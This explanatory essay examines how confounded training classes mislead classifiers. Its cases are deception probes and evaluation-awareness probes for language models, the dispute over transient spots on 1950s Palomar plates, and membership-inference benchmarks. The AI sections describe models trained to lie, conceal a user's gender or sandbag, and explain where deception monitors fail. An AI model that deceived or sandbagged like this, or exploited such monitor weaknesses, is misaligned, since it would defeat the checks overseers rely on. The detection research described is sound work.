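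Nobody can look up whether a model is lying, so researchers usually create the labels with instructions. The best-known example is *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025). *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes that paper's main training set. An honest example opens with "Pretend you are an honest person making statements about the world", and the deceptive version has "a deceptive person" instead. In both cases, the researchers then give the model the same factual statement as if the model had written it. They ignore the last five tokens, so in a sentence about the blue whale, for example, the part they use ends before the sentence becomes true or false.

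Both classes contain the same true statements, so the probe can't separate them by topic, length or factual accuracy, but the deceptive class contains no lies. A single word in the prompt determines the label, and the method relies on the assumption that this word puts the model into a state that recurs when it deceives without being told to. The word may also change the role the model plays, the tone it prepares to use, and whether a true statement obeys the instruction. A second training set in the same paper uses short role-plays in which a character has a reason either to tell the truth or to lie. The replies in that set also differ between the classes, so role, motive, tone and falsehood all vary together.

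The instruction-pair probe did well on tests very different from its training sentences. Natarajan and colleagues report AUCs above 0.96 in tests that included insider trading, where a model playing a stock trader can hide from its boss that it acted on an illegal tip, and sandbagging, where a model deliberately does badly on a test of its abilities.

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues also set a threshold aiming to flag 1% of ordinary, harmless replies, and reported catching 96% of the lies in a role-play test. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, could reproduce that figure only by copying an apparent error in the published code, which set the threshold from the scores of individual tokens instead of whole replies. Correcting the error reduced the share of lies caught to 73.2%. The correction doesn't affect the AUCs or the question of what the probe detects.

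### Honest replies that resemble lies

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues acknowledged that their probes might respond to the subject of deception instead of deception itself. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (*Position*, 2026) tested this on Llama 3.3 70B with replies that are false, or sound like lies, although the model isn't trying to fool anyone. In separate tests, the model completes a sentence sarcastically, plays "Wrong Answers Only", and recites a student's invented excuse about a grandmother's surgery while playing an actor rehearsing a scene.

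The instruction-pair and role-play probes both flagged between 87% and 100% of the replies in these three tests and in a fourth that the paper calls "counterfactual". When the model paraphrased or translated a character's lie, or spoke as an alien new to Earth, both flagged fewer than 36%. When it spoke as a medieval peasant with mistaken beliefs, the role-play probe flagged 96% of the replies and the instruction-pair probe flagged 4%.

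That last result is evidence against the simplest explanation, that the instruction-pair probe detects any false statement, because the peasant also says false things, such as that the human eye can see evil spirits. One difference is that under the sarcasm and "Wrong Answers Only" prompts the model has to give something other than the right answer, much as it does under the training instruction, while under the peasant prompt it has to give what the character believes. The low rate for the alien may be weaker evidence, since in the paper's example the alien correctly names Russia as the largest country. Averaging may also have helped with the paraphrases, because the model surrounded them with honest remarks about having rephrased the text.

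Gupta and colleagues caution that their results may not carry over to other probes or models. They also filled only one of the two empty cells, the one for honest replies that carry the cue. A false-positive rate depends on the threshold, and without lies in the same formats, we can't tell whether the probes would have scored lies even higher than these honest replies.

### Eight published probes under the same prompt

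*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, September 2026) includes both true and false answers from three language models. The models answered 1,486 factual questions twice, once as an ordinary assistant and once as one of 15 characters who reject the facts, such as a flat-earther, a medieval physician or a wizard from Harry Potter. The study counts an answer as a lie if it contradicts what the model consistently says as an assistant, even when the character would believe it.

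In this form, all the false answers follow a character prompt and all the true ones follow the assistant prompt, so the system prompt (standing instructions placed before the conversation) reveals every label. The researchers therefore also placed both answers to each question after the same character prompt, so that the prompt no longer reveals the label. But the true answer then breaks character, and the model would be less likely to produce it.

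Three smaller test sets each turn one suspected cue against the truth:

- **Likelihood.** A quiz awards points for wrong answers, and nearly all the earlier answers in the transcript are wrong, so the model assigns a higher probability to another wrong one.
- **Persona belief.** The prompt says that a character called Nora privately thinks 7 × 6 is 13, but leaves the reply free to disagree.
- **Compliance.** The prompt demands an answer in square brackets, and the two replies to "What is 7+6?" are "(13)" and "[11]".

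The table gives results for Llama 3.3 70B, with each probe named for the contrast between its training classes. An AUC above 0.5 means true answers tend to get the more honest scores.

| Training contrast | Separate prompts | Same character prompt | Likelihood | Persona belief | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction pairs (Goldowsky-Dill) | 0.86 | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.75 | 0.17 |
| Role-play (Goldowsky-Dill) | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.39 |
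| "Are you being deceptive?", yes or no (Goldowsky-Dill) | 0.20 | 0.66 | 0.64 | 0.00 | 0.96 |
| Earlier version of the instruction pairs | 0.92 | 0.82 | 0.59 | 1.00 | 0.07 |
| "Did you lie?", asked after honest and dishonest replies | 0.90 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.14 |
| True and false replies to the same prompt | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.64 | 1.00 | 0.03 |
| "Are you a helpful AI?", yes or no | 0.55 | 0.33 | 0.79 | 1.00 | 0.05 |
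| True and false statements, plain text | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.98 | 0.62 | 0.07 |
| The same statements, in chat format | 0.90 | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0.79 | 0.11 |
| New probe (described below) | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The chat-format row is the researchers' own adaptation of the published probe in the row above. Most of the older probes look usable when the prompts are separate. But on the compliance test, all but one of them usually rank the wrong answer as more honest, and the exception ranks answers backwards when the prompts are separate.

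A true answer from a flat-earther is unnatural text, and strange text could upset any probe. To check for this, the researchers placed both answers after the assistant prompt, where the false one is out of place. Most probes did better there than under the character prompt. The "Did you lie?" probe scored 0.99, against 0.33. Obedience and likelihood favour the true answer under the assistant prompt and the false answer under the character prompt, so these two scores roughly correspond to a + b and a − b in the formula above. This gives a = 1.4 for truth and b = 2.0 for the cues. For the instruction-pair probe, the values are 0.5 and 0.8. These figures are rough because the scores average over 15 characters and may not be normally distributed, but they suggest that both probes carry some information about truth and give more weight to something else.

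The instruction pairs may explain this. When a dishonest instruction is followed by the start of a true statement, the model also seems to be disobeying the instruction. If disobedience distinguishes the deceptive class in training, a probe will tend to score a truthful but disobedient answer as a lie.

The new probe's training set includes examples that break this link. In one, the prompt instructs the model always to answer "No", the question asks whether oxygen has the symbol O, and "Yes" is labeled honest. Adding such questions to the chat-format training set raised the AUC under the character prompt from 0.89 to 0.98, even when the questions covered no new subject matter. The character test is better evidence than the perfect scores on the likelihood and compliance tests, because the training examples separate the same cues as those two tests. On the character test, the new probe scored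 poorly in fictional worlds, with only 0.69 for the Harry Potter wizard on Gemma 3 27B.

A probe that passes such tests may still depend on a cue they don't cover. On Gemma 4 31B, the "Did you lie?" probe scored at least 0.99 on all three cue tests but 0.17 under the shared character prompt. Some other cue must be affecting the score there, and von Klinski and colleagues haven't identified it.

### Lies without an instruction to lie

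The remaining cell of the first table, a lie that the prompt doesn't ask for, is the hardest to fill. Cooney and colleagues trained 13 models to hide something. One family of models acts as though the user is a woman and picks feminine word forms when translating into French, but denies knowing the user's gender when asked. The researchers first prompted the model to behave this way, then trained it on the resulting conversations with the prompt removed. For comparison, they asked the model about things unrelated to its secret, such as the user's age.

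The instruction-pair method had a median balanced accuracy of 0.85 on lies that a prompt had requested and 0.52 on the trained lies. Its AUC fell less, from 0.91 to 0.75, so it still tended to score lies above honest answers, but its threshold no longer separated the two well. The balanced accuracy of the "Did you lie?" probe, which Cooney and colleagues designed, fell from 0.81 to 0.65.

Removing the instruction doesn't explain all of these drops. With the gender secret back in a prompt, the instruction-pair probe's balanced accuracy was still little better than chance, so it fails on this kind of lie with or without the instruction. The "Did you lie?" probe recovered to 0.85, which suggests that the training caused its drop.

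The best detector, a second language model that read the first one's written reasoning, had a balanced accuracy of 0.82. But Cooney and colleagues had discarded conversations in which the reasoning showed no clear sign of the secret. They point out that this selection rule favours a detector that reads reasoning.

### A confounder, several kinds of deception, or an unclear target?

Von Klinski and colleagues attribute these probes' failures to confounders in the training data. Natarajan and colleagues argue instead that deception comes in several kinds and that no single probe will catch them all.

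Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 instruction-pair probes on Gemma 2 9B, varying the instructions, the factual statements, the layer and the choice of tokens. The instructions explained 70.6% of the variation in AUC, and none of the other three choices explained more than 3%. On Llama 3.3 70B, the instructions explained 71.0%. Natarajan and colleagues conclude that the probes capture an intent to deceive rather than the content of what the model says.

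The figures don't show that the probe learned intent, though. Each statement appears in both classes, so it can't help separate them, and changing the statements should matter little whatever the probe learns. Only the instruction differs between the classes, and its effect would dominate just as much if the probe had learned a role, an expectation of disobedience, or the word "deceptive".

There is better evidence for several kinds of deception. Natarajan and colleagues wrote instruction pairs for 16 kinds, such as bluffing, concealment and white lies. Picking the best of the resulting probes for each of ten test sets raised the average AUC from 0.689 to 0.797, but the probes were picked after seeing the results. They also wrote a separate test set for each kind, and the matching probe came in the top three for 8 of the 16, when about three would be expected by chance. When they split each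 of the ten test sets in half, the best probe on one half was also the best on the other 45% of the time, against 6% by chance. But both halves of a test set share its confounders, so the same probe may win on both because it responds to those confounders rather than to deception.

One of Natarajan and colleagues' own results fits the confounder explanation better. On a set of questions that put a model under pressure to lie about facts it knows, the standard instruction-pair probe had an AUC of 0.374. A probe that had only learned the wrong kind of deception should score about 0.5. A score well below that suggests the probe relies on a cue that is stronger in the honest answers than in the lies. In one example, the model is instructed to protect Boeing's reputation, and the probe flags a truthful answer about faults in the 737 MAX. Natarajan and colleagues suggest that the probe may classify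 honest answers as deceptive when the model's role calls for a lie, which is similar to the compliance effect in the September study.

A third position is that nobody has defined the target clearly enough to say whether the probes fail. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue this in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*. Chughtai also co-wrote the 2025 probe paper. They want to detect strategic deception, which they define as systematically trying to cause a false belief in order to achieve some outcome. When they had Gemini 2.5 Pro play a secret-service agent whom the President questions about a security breach, it denied the breach but added stage directions, as if writing fiction. If it was writing fiction, the denial was not an attempt to deceive anyone. In another test, they told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, and found it very hard to make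 it give up that identity. They suggest the prompt had changed what the model believed, in which case its answer was a mistake and not a lie.

"Belief" here means whatever best predicts the model's behaviour across situations. The evidence on role-play is mixed. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) used truth probes on models playing historical figures. On a scale where false statements average 0 and true ones 1, training Llama on a figure's replies raised the score of that figure's false beliefs by only 0.05. Training that made a model broadly malicious raised the score of denials and endorsements of historical atrocities by 0.28. The small shift from role-play training suggests that a role-playing model usually still represents the character's claims as false, but the probes may have confounders of their own.

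The results depend on how lying is defined. Gupta and colleagues label a medieval peasant's false beliefs honest, while von Klinski and colleagues label a medieval physician's false beliefs lies, reasoning that the user receives the same wrong information either way. A probe that flags both fails the first test and passes the second. If the probe is meant to detect any statement the model would otherwise call false, it is right in most of the cases where it flags sarcasm or recitation.

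Relabelling the same replies under each definition of deception would show how many of the errors depend on the definition. The compliance errors would remain, because no definition makes "(13)" a more deceptive answer to 7 + 6 than "[11]", even if neither answer is deceptive.

To test for several kinds of deception, researchers could train one probe per kind, with obedience and likelihood balanced inside each training set, and compare them with a single probe trained on all the sets. If each specialised probe still did better than the single probe on its own kind and worse on the others, the kinds would really differ. If the single probe did as well, the earlier differences probably came from the wording of the instructions. Cooney and colleagues ran part of this test. They trained probes for 31 models on Natarajan and colleagues' more varied data, but didn't balance the cues. Median balanced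 accuracy fell from 0.84 to 0.81, so variety alone didn't help.

Smith and colleagues propose testing for strategic deception by varying the situation and checking whether the model's behaviour changes accordingly. A model that lies to mislead should behave differently when it learns that the listener already knows the truth, whereas a model that lies by trained reflex would keep lying.

For now, confounding is the best-supported explanation for the instruction-pair probes' failures, because changing only the training examples fixed much of the problem. But that improvement was on false statements, and detecting concealment or true but misleading statements may still require separate probes.

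### Probes for whether a model recognises a test

Researchers also use probes to check whether a model can tell a test from ordinary use, since such a model might behave differently when it isn't being tested. They typically train the probes to distinguish standard benchmark questions from real users' messages. Benchmark questions tend to be multiple-choice or otherwise rigidly formatted, so format and purpose vary together.

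Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, added the missing combinations for Llama 3.1 8B. Devbunova had a language model rewrite user messages as benchmark questions and used opening lines from a set of dialogue exercises as conversational test items. After matching the lengths of the benchmark questions and user messages, Devbunova trained one probe on the usual contrast and another on all four groups. The table shows the share of prompts each probe classified as a test.

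| Prompts | Usual training | All four groups |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Conversational test items | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| User messages | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| User messages rewritten as benchmark questions | 94.5% | 7.2% |

The usual probe responds almost entirely to format. Rewriting the user messages in an academic tone without changing their layout had almost no effect, so the probe is detecting the template rather than the formality. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) cites this concern about artifacts as the reason for its own controls.

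The second probe was less successful than the table suggests. All the user messages came from one collection, ShareGPT, and none of the test items did, so the probe could have learned to recognise ShareGPT's subject matter. The conversational items are also a weak stand-in for tests, since a single line of dialogue hardly looks like one. Devbunova then tried both probes on 920 prompts from AdvBench and HarmBench, two safety benchmarks that exist only to test models. Neither probe classified any of the prompts as a test.

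## A dispute over stars and defects on old photographic plates

Devbunova could generate the missing test cases with a language model, but astronomers arguing about photographs from the 1950s can't go back and record a known flash of light. Their dispute concerns star-like spots on the Palomar plates that Hambly and Blair studied. Each spot appears on one exposure, and modern surveys show nothing in the same place.

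VASCO, a project led by the astronomer Beatriz Villarroel, has catalogued more than 107,000 such spots. Villarroel thinks some of them are flashes of sunlight off objects that were in orbit years before the first satellite. Scientific American's *UFOs Are Just One Explanation for Mysterious Patterns in Old Telescope Data* also gives a more ordinary explanation, dust or flaws in the emulsion, the light-sensitive coating on the glass. The argument over classifiers began with nine spots on plate E0070, from April 1950. They are missing from the overlapping plate E0086, which the observatory exposed six days later. Each side has since trained a classifier that supports its own explanation, and in both cases the choice of training examples weakens the result.

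### How Hambly and Blair built their classes

Hambly and Blair started from a catalogue of the marks that software had detected on each scanned plate. They kept marks brighter than magnitude 19.5 that did not merge with a neighbour and had no serious quality warning. They applied these cuts to each mark before forming the three classes, so the cuts apply equally to all three. The later rules differ between the classes.

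| Class | Rule |
|---|---|
| Star | Within 1 arcsecond of a Gaia star with a RUWE below 1.4 |
| Galaxy | Within 1 arcsecond of a source in Pan-STARRS, a modern sky survey, that appears in two colour bands, looks more extended than a star and is brighter than magnitude 21 |
| Spurious | Nothing within 5 arcseconds in the same catalogues, with the quality criteria dropped |

Some marks belong to no class, including every star with a RUWE of 1.4 or more. Hambly and Blair also kept the nine disputed spots out of the training set.

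They trained a separate random forest for each plate. In both forests, the profile statistic accounted for about half of the measured importance. This statistic compares how sharply a mark's light falls off with how sharply a typical star's light does on the same plate.

| Feature | Importance, E0070 | Importance, E0086 |
|---|---|---|
| Profile statistic | 50.5% | 45.8% |
| Elongation | 16.6% | 16.9% |
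| Area | 16.2% | 17.2% |
| Brightness | 10.6% | 12.7% |
| Horizontal position on the plate | 3.3% | 3.9% |
| Vertical position on the plate | 2.8% | 3.5% |

The E0070 classifier had an overall precision of 81%. For the nine spots, the probabilities it assigned to "bad" (the label for the spurious class) ranged from 62% to 99% and averaged 83%. Nearly all the remaining probability went to "star". Hambly and Blair reason that a classifier this precise should get about eight of the nine right.

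That reasoning treats the nine as a random draw from the test set, where the classes were the same size. The classifier had a recall of 72%, and the published figures imply a false-alarm rate of about 5%. If both rates held for all of the roughly 80,000 marks on the plate, only about half of the 8,000 it called bad would meet the definition of spurious. Hambly and Blair do not make this rough estimate, and it matters little for the nine spots, which already meet the definition. The question is whether these unmatched spots are flashes or defects, and the classifier had no class for flashes.

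### A one-sided filter and a mixed class

In 2025, Villarroel and colleagues objected that the spurious class was selected by the same rule VASCO uses to find its candidates: no counterpart in Gaia or Pan-STARRS within 5 arcseconds. So they were not surprised that the nine spots were classified as spurious.

The objection is half right. The classifier's inputs did not include whether a mark had a match, and its training data did not include the nine spots, so the shared rule alone could not have produced their scores. The spots' measurements had to look more like those of other unmatched marks than like those of stars. But "bad" is a misleading name for a class that would include any real flashes along with emulsion holes and dust.

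This mixing changes what the spurious label means, which is a separate fault from the one-sided RUWE filter, which changes which stars the classifier is trained on. If Hambly and Blair put the high-RUWE stars back, flashes and defects would still share a label. Replacing the spurious class with confirmed defects would fix that, but the star class might still be unrepresentatively clean.

The RUWE filter probably doesn't explain the nine spots' "bad" scores, although none of the papers in the dispute makes this point. By the log-odds identity, removing untidy stars makes untidy images look more like flaws to the classifier and tidy ones more like stars. The nine spots are rounder and sharper than most stars, so the filter should have lowered their "bad" scores if it affected them at all.

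The mixed class is the bigger problem because a flash might look like a defect. Villarroel and colleagues explain that moving air, wind and small tracking errors typically each blur a star by 1 to 3 arcseconds during a long exposure. A flash lasting less than a second would avoid most of this blurring and leave a sharper, rounder spot. If so, flashes and sharp-edged defects would both look sharper than stars. Suppose the classifier called 90% of each bad. A "bad" score would then not change the odds that a spot was a flash rather than one of these defects.

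The physics is plausible but needs testing on plates of this kind. Watters, Dominé and colleagues (2026) write in *Critical Evaluation of Studies Alleging Evidence for Technosignatures* that it remains open whether flashes leave narrower images in this survey, and whether some defects do too.

### Evidence that doesn't depend on the classifier

Hambly and Blair had other reasons to suspect defects. They examined the Edinburgh copies of the plates under a microscope and found the nine spots generally more concentrated and circular than stars of similar brightness. They also found holes and bubbles in the emulsion.

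The profile statistic supports the same conclusion and doesn't depend on training classes. Stars on the plate average 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and all nine spots scored −1 or lower. For nine independent stars, the chance of that is about 0.16⁹, or one in 16 million. Villarroel and colleagues reply that eight of the nine fall within the normal range for stars. That is true of those spots individually, but it doesn't explain why all nine are sharper than the average star.

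They also object that fainter stars leave narrower images, so a fair comparison needs stars of equal brightness. Hambly and Blair's plot weakens this objection, because it shows the stars centred on zero at every magnitude. I worry more about location, which nobody in the dispute seems to have raised for this statistic.

The odds of one in 16 million assume that the nine spots are independent, but they lie close together, so a patch of unusually good focus would sharpen all of them at once. Comparing the spots with the stars immediately around them would settle whether this happened.

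The profiles show only that the spots are not ordinary stars, and Villarroel and colleagues agree that most of VASCO's spots are not. Hambly and Blair's count of similar marks is more relevant to whether the spots are flashes or defects. In the strip of sky that both plates cover, they found more than 100 marks on E0086 that are missing from E0070 and resemble the nine in brightness, elongation and area. If these marks are flashes, such flashes were very common in the 1950s.

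Hambly and Blair also suggest that the defects could have arisen during copying. The observatory's staff copied each original negative onto a glass positive, then made new negatives from the positive. A hole in the positive's emulsion would print as a dark spot on every later copy. Both digitised versions of the survey come from such copies, so a spot that appears in both may not have been on the original. Hambly and Blair could not estimate how common the holes are, because the scanning software ignored marks lighter than the sky.

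Checking the original plates could test this idea, since a spot missing from the original must be a copying flaw. Hambly told Scientific American that examining original plates under a microscope gives a feeling for what is real. A spot on the original could still be a flaw in the emulsion, though, and examination under a microscope has not always settled such disputes. Watters and colleagues recount a search of old plates for flashes from gamma-ray bursts, in which several groups examined the same plate and reached different conclusions.

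The best evidence for real flashes without a classifier comes from another telescope. Busko (2026), in *Fast Astronomical Transients in Archival Photographic Plates*, searched 278 pairs of plates from a Hamburg telescope whose mirror produces coma, which smears off-centre stars into small comet shapes that line up with the centre of the plate and grow towards its edge. Busko lists 11 vanishing or appearing spots that show this pattern, three of them very bright, and argues that emulsion flaws would not naturally reproduce it.

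This is a good test because it depends on light having passed through the telescope. But Busko judged the shapes by eye and accepts that confirmation bias is a valid concern for the fainter spots. Three of the 11 lie in the central zone of their plate, where coma is weakest. Watters and colleagues also cite laboratory plates, exposed only to diffuse light, on which some faults near the edges had comet-like shapes. Counting the flaws whose tails point the wrong way would show how often a tail points the right way by chance.

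Busko does not claim that the result applies to spots on other plates. The Palomar survey used a Schmidt camera, a design that produces very little coma. On plates from a similar camera in Hamburg, Busko found a small but significant group of round defects that could not be distinguished from stars by profile, width or circularity. Hambly and Blair's classifier relies mainly on such measurements.

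### A classifier trained on hand-sorted spots

*Machine Learning Supports Existence of Previously Unrecognized Transient Astronomical Phenomena* (Bruehl, Doherty and colleagues, 2026) used labels based on human judgement. Villarroel, a co-author, inspected 250 pairs of red and blue images taken 30 minutes apart, and labelled 134 spots as likely real and 116 as defects. Bruehl, whom Villarroel had trained, checked some of the labels. Both classes came from VASCO's candidates, so they had passed the same catalogue checks. This design avoids the one-sided RUWE cut.

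The study also has a one-sided filter, however, because the team chose defects that were clearly identifiable, such as dust, hairs, scratches and exposure problems. The disputed defects look like stars. A round emulsion hole would tend to be either left out of the training set or labelled "likely real". The study therefore leaves out the hard cases, like a medical study that compares severely ill patients with healthy volunteers.

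The classifier, which averages four tree-based models, had an AUC of 0.81. Bruehl and colleagues argue that this rules out every spot being a defect, because the labels would then be random and the AUC would be about 0.5. That conclusion doesn't follow, because Villarroel sorted the spots by appearance. The labels would carry information about appearance even if all 250 spots were defects, and a classifier could reach 0.81 by separating star-like defects from messy ones. None of the other papers raises this objection. Bruehl and colleagues name their reliance on expert opinion as the study's main limitation and compare it to psychiatric diagnosis, which also lacks an objective standard.

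The inputs raise a further problem. Of the 23 predictors, seven come from the candidate catalogue, ten from the image of the spot (including its distance to the plate's edge), and six from the plate as a whole (including a quality rating and the share of faint candidates). Bruehl and colleagues ranked the predictors by SHAP value, which measures how far each one moves the classifier's output, and the top five were all plate-level.

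A plate-level predictor has the same value for every spot on a plate, so it can't help tell real spots from defects on the same plate. It can still help predict the labels if the spots labelled real came mostly from good plates and the defects from poor ones. The team describes no step that kept spots from the same plate in the same fold, so the five-fold cross-validation would not expose this.

### Scores that carry the date and the place

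Bruehl and colleagues scored all 107,875 candidates and divided them by score into ten equal groups. In the top group, 13.6% of the spots came from nights within a day of an American nuclear test, compared with 11.1% in the other nine. The top group also had the fewest spots in Earth's shadow, 0.31% compared with the 0.69% expected from the survey's coverage. An object shining by reflected sunlight would go dark there. They argue that neither pattern would strengthen with the score if the spots were all defects.

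But each plate was exposed on one night and pointed at one patch of sky, so a score that uses plate-level predictors can depend on both the date and the position. The papers do not draw this inference, but the effect could be large enough to matter. Suppose that 20% of the spots on good plates reach the top group, compared with 5% of those on other plates. If good plates supplied 57% of the spots from nights near a nuclear test and 41% of the rest, that alone would produce roughly the 13.6% and 11.1%. Only 26 of the 370 observing nights fell near a test, so an imbalance of that size could arise by chance.

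Bruehl and colleagues call the comparison between groups descriptive. For their main test, they add up the scores for each night and shuffle the "near a test" label among nights, which gives a one-sided p-value of 0.024. Shuffling by night correctly treats the night as the unit of analysis, but the nightly totals still include the plate-level predictors.

The shadow result is based on even less evidence. A share of 0.31% is about 33 spots, whereas the survey's coverage predicts about 75. Watters and colleagues found that only ten plates overlapped the shadow, so a few poor plates among them could keep many spots out of the top group. In their smaller sample, a single plate supplied 36 of the 66 spots in the shadow. The group with the second-lowest scores also had significantly fewer spots in shadow than expected, which would be unexpected if low scores indicate defects.

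Doherty (2026), in *Statistically Significant Linear Alignments Among High-Confidence Transient Candidates on POSS-I Photographic Plates*, used the same scores to select 36,215 spots with a probability of at least 0.5. Calling these spots "high-confidence" is generous. The classifier recognised 71% of the spots that Villarroel had called real and 71% of the defects. If those rates applied at the same threshold across the whole catalogue, about 11% of all candidates and only about 23% of the selected ones would be real by Villarroel's standard. Bruehl and colleagues tried to calibrate the scores and gave up, so a score of 0.8 does not mean an 80% chance that the spot is real.

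Doherty reports that the share of spots near the ecliptic, the plane in which the planets move, falls from 26.0% among the lowest-scoring spots to 15.9% among the highest-scoring. Doherty calls this an independent physical property, arguing that the classifier was trained on the shapes of spots and had no access to ecliptic coordinates. But the classifier also used plate-level predictors. A plate is 6 degrees wide and the band around the ecliptic is 20 degrees wide, so most plates lie wholly inside or outside the band. A classifier that scores spots higher on some plates than on others can therefore produce this trend.

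One of Doherty's tests does control for the plate. Doherty took close pairs of high-scoring spots, treated them as objects in high orbit, and projected their positions onto the Earth's surface. One cell of the map contained 33 of the 189 pairs, or 17.5%, compared with 3.2% of the low-scoring pairs. Doherty then shuffled the high scores among spots on the same plate, and the cell still held 28.3 pairs on average. Most of the excess therefore came from which plates the high-scoring spots were on. The remaining excess had a p-value of 0.045, which Doherty calls marginal.

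### Where the spots lie on the plates

Watters and colleagues examined two public sets of VASCO's spots, one of 171,753 and a heavily filtered one of 5,399. In both, the spots become denser towards the edges and corners of the plates. By contrast, marks that appear on both the red and the blue plates, which are almost certainly real objects in the sky, become slightly sparser towards the edges, where the telescope gathers less light. There is no reason to expect real flashes to be concentrated near the edge of a plate, but one laboratory study found that star-like emulsion faults are. The number of spots per plate in the larger set also varies widely, from 0 to 2,149.

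Villarroel, Streblyanska and colleagues (2026), in *A Response to paper Critical Evaluation of Studies Alleging Evidence for Technosignatures*, reply that the excess is significant only beyond about 2.5 degrees from the centre, once they allow for overlapping plates. That region, however, covers about 45% of a plate 6 degrees square. They had already repeated an earlier shadow test using only spots within 2 degrees of the centre. The deficit stayed at about 30%, but its significance fell from 7.6 standard errors to 2.6, which they attribute to the smaller sample.

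They also object that the comparison set excludes brief flashes by design. But Watters and colleagues used the set to check whether the telescope and emulsion make detections more likely near the edges, and ordinary stars are enough for that check. The exclusion would matter if they had used the set to estimate how many flashes there were.

The reply's point about contamination is stronger. A sample can contain many defects and still reveal a real effect if the defects are unrelated to what the researchers are testing. But only ten plates cover the shadow, so defects that cluster by plate may not meet that condition.

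Villarroel and colleagues then used the new classifier to judge the filtered sample. Of the spots in the filtered sample that also appear in the main catalogue, 25.7% scored above 0.5, compared with 32.4% of the whole catalogue, and they conclude that the filtered sample is less pure. That conclusion assumes that the classifier can recognise real flashes, which is what is in dispute. An ordinary star that had slipped through the catalogue checks could also score well, and Doherty found such stars in at least three of the alignments. Stricter filtering might therefore lower the scores by removing stars.

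Both classifiers used position as an input, one as plate coordinates and the other as distance to the edge. If defects are more common near the edges, position helps identify them, but a classifier that uses it is no longer classifying a spot by its appearance alone.

### Tests that would help

The number of marks that Hambly and Blair's classifier called bad rises steeply towards the faint end, so brightness, and its effect on a mark's area, may help to separate their classes. Pairing each spurious mark with a star of the same magnitude from the same part of the plate would address this one confounder. Busko compared each candidate with nearby stars within 0.1 magnitude, but by eye. Nobody appears to have rescored or retrained either classifier on matched classes.

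Researchers could measure the effect of the RUWE cut with a null comparison, training the same kind of forest to separate stars that pass the cut from equally bright stars that fail it. An AUC near 0.5 would suggest that the cut leaves no usable trace on the plate. They could also run the existing classifier on the stars that fail and count how many it labels as bad. The data are public, and Hambly and Blair published example database queries, but neither result seems to have appeared. Villarroel and colleagues' 2025 comparison can't measure the cut's effect because it included only stars with a RUWE below 1.

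For the Bruehl classifier, the obvious ablation is to drop the six plate-level predictors and the number of comparison stars, which is also a property of the plate. The researchers should keep all of a plate's spots in the same fold and then repeat the tests on dates and shadow. A selection-only baseline trained on just the plate-level predictors would show how much of the 0.81 comes from the plates. Neither the ablation nor the baseline appears to have been published, and Doherty's same-plate shuffle is the closest substitute. The shuffle would still be worth running after the ablation, because the sharpness of a spot would still carry some information about its plate.

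None of these tests would supply the missing class of known flashes. To get one, Watters and colleagues propose photographing flashes with a similar telescope and emulsion, and examining satellite glints on plates from after 1957. Plates exposed only to diffuse light could supply the class of known defects, since any star-like spot on them must be a defect. The laboratory studies that Watters and colleagues cite exposed other emulsions this way, and found the equivalent of 83 such spots per Palomar plate on one emulsion and 475 on another.

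## Building classes that differ only in the target

The most reliable remedies are applied before or during data collection, when the builder of a new dataset can still control how examples enter each class. This is not possible for historical data such as photographs of the sky in 1950, which cannot be taken again. An existing dataset can be repaired, but this is less reliable and depends on knowing how its builder selected the examples.

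### Assigning the target at random

When researchers can control which examples get the target property, such as which documents a language model trains on, they can assign it at random. The two groups then differ only by chance in the attributes they had before the assignment, including those nobody recorded. Any systematic difference that appears afterwards comes from the target or from how the researchers treated the groups. Researchers can't use this method for diseases, because they can't assign them to people.

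Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, repeated a late 50-billion-token stage of training for the open model OLMo 2 1B. They formed 7,814 pairs of documents, mostly scientific papers, Wikipedia pages and StackExchange posts. The documents in each pair came from the same kind of source and had similar lengths and similar losses under the model before this stage. They inserted one document from each pair, chosen at random, into the training data. For comparison, they used a run the model's developer had already released, which had the same data in the same order without the insertions.

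The main analysis covers 4,832 pairs in which the model was trained on the inserted document once. Membership inference attacks that used only the trained model had AUCs between 0.52 and 0.57. Subtracting the comparison model's score for the same document raised the AUC to 0.767, but a single threshold still identified only 3.8% of members at a 1% false-positive rate. Training therefore leaves a trace that the ordinary attacks mostly miss. No score on a test set with older members and newer non-members could have shown this.

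Randomisation protects only against differences that exist before assignment. In one group of pairs, Banaei and colleagues inserted text taken from a paper's LaTeX source, while the held-out partner's text came from a PDF. The comparison model had trained on neither text, yet its scores separated the two with an AUC of 0.84. When they rescored both in the same format, the AUC was 0.48 for LaTeX and 0.47 for PDF. A model that never had the target property is a useful null comparison because its scores should not separate the classes.

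Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025, *Hubble*) inserted passages, biographies and test questions into training data a random number of times, from 0 to 256. On their largest model, four standard attacks had AUCs of 0.52 to 0.58 for texts inserted once and 0.95 to 1.0 for texts inserted 256 times. The main drawback is the compute needed for training, which was about 200,000 GPU hours for the whole set of models.

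Some ways of randomising the classes take less compute. Developers usually shuffle their training data, so *CheckMIABench* (2026) takes a model saved partway through training and treats the data before that point as members and the data after it as non-members. This takes almost no extra compute if the developer has published the saved models and the training order. Researchers can also randomise which examples are used for fine-tuning, which is further training on a small dataset and needs little compute. *When Routing Reveals Membership* (2026) shuffled a pool of 24,606 scientific papers and drew 2,500 members and 2,500 non-members for each experiment. Both projects also check that classifiers with no access to the model can't separate the classes.

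### Drawing both classes from one pool

Researchers can't assign a disease, but they can collect sick and healthy people by the same rules. They define one pool that matches the deployment pool as closely as possible and draw entries from it at random. They then apply every filter to every entry and record what each filter removes. Somebody labels the entries only after this filtering, without seeing the variables that the filters used. A labeller who knows that an image barely passed a quality check may be more likely to call it a defect, which would make the labels depend on the filter.

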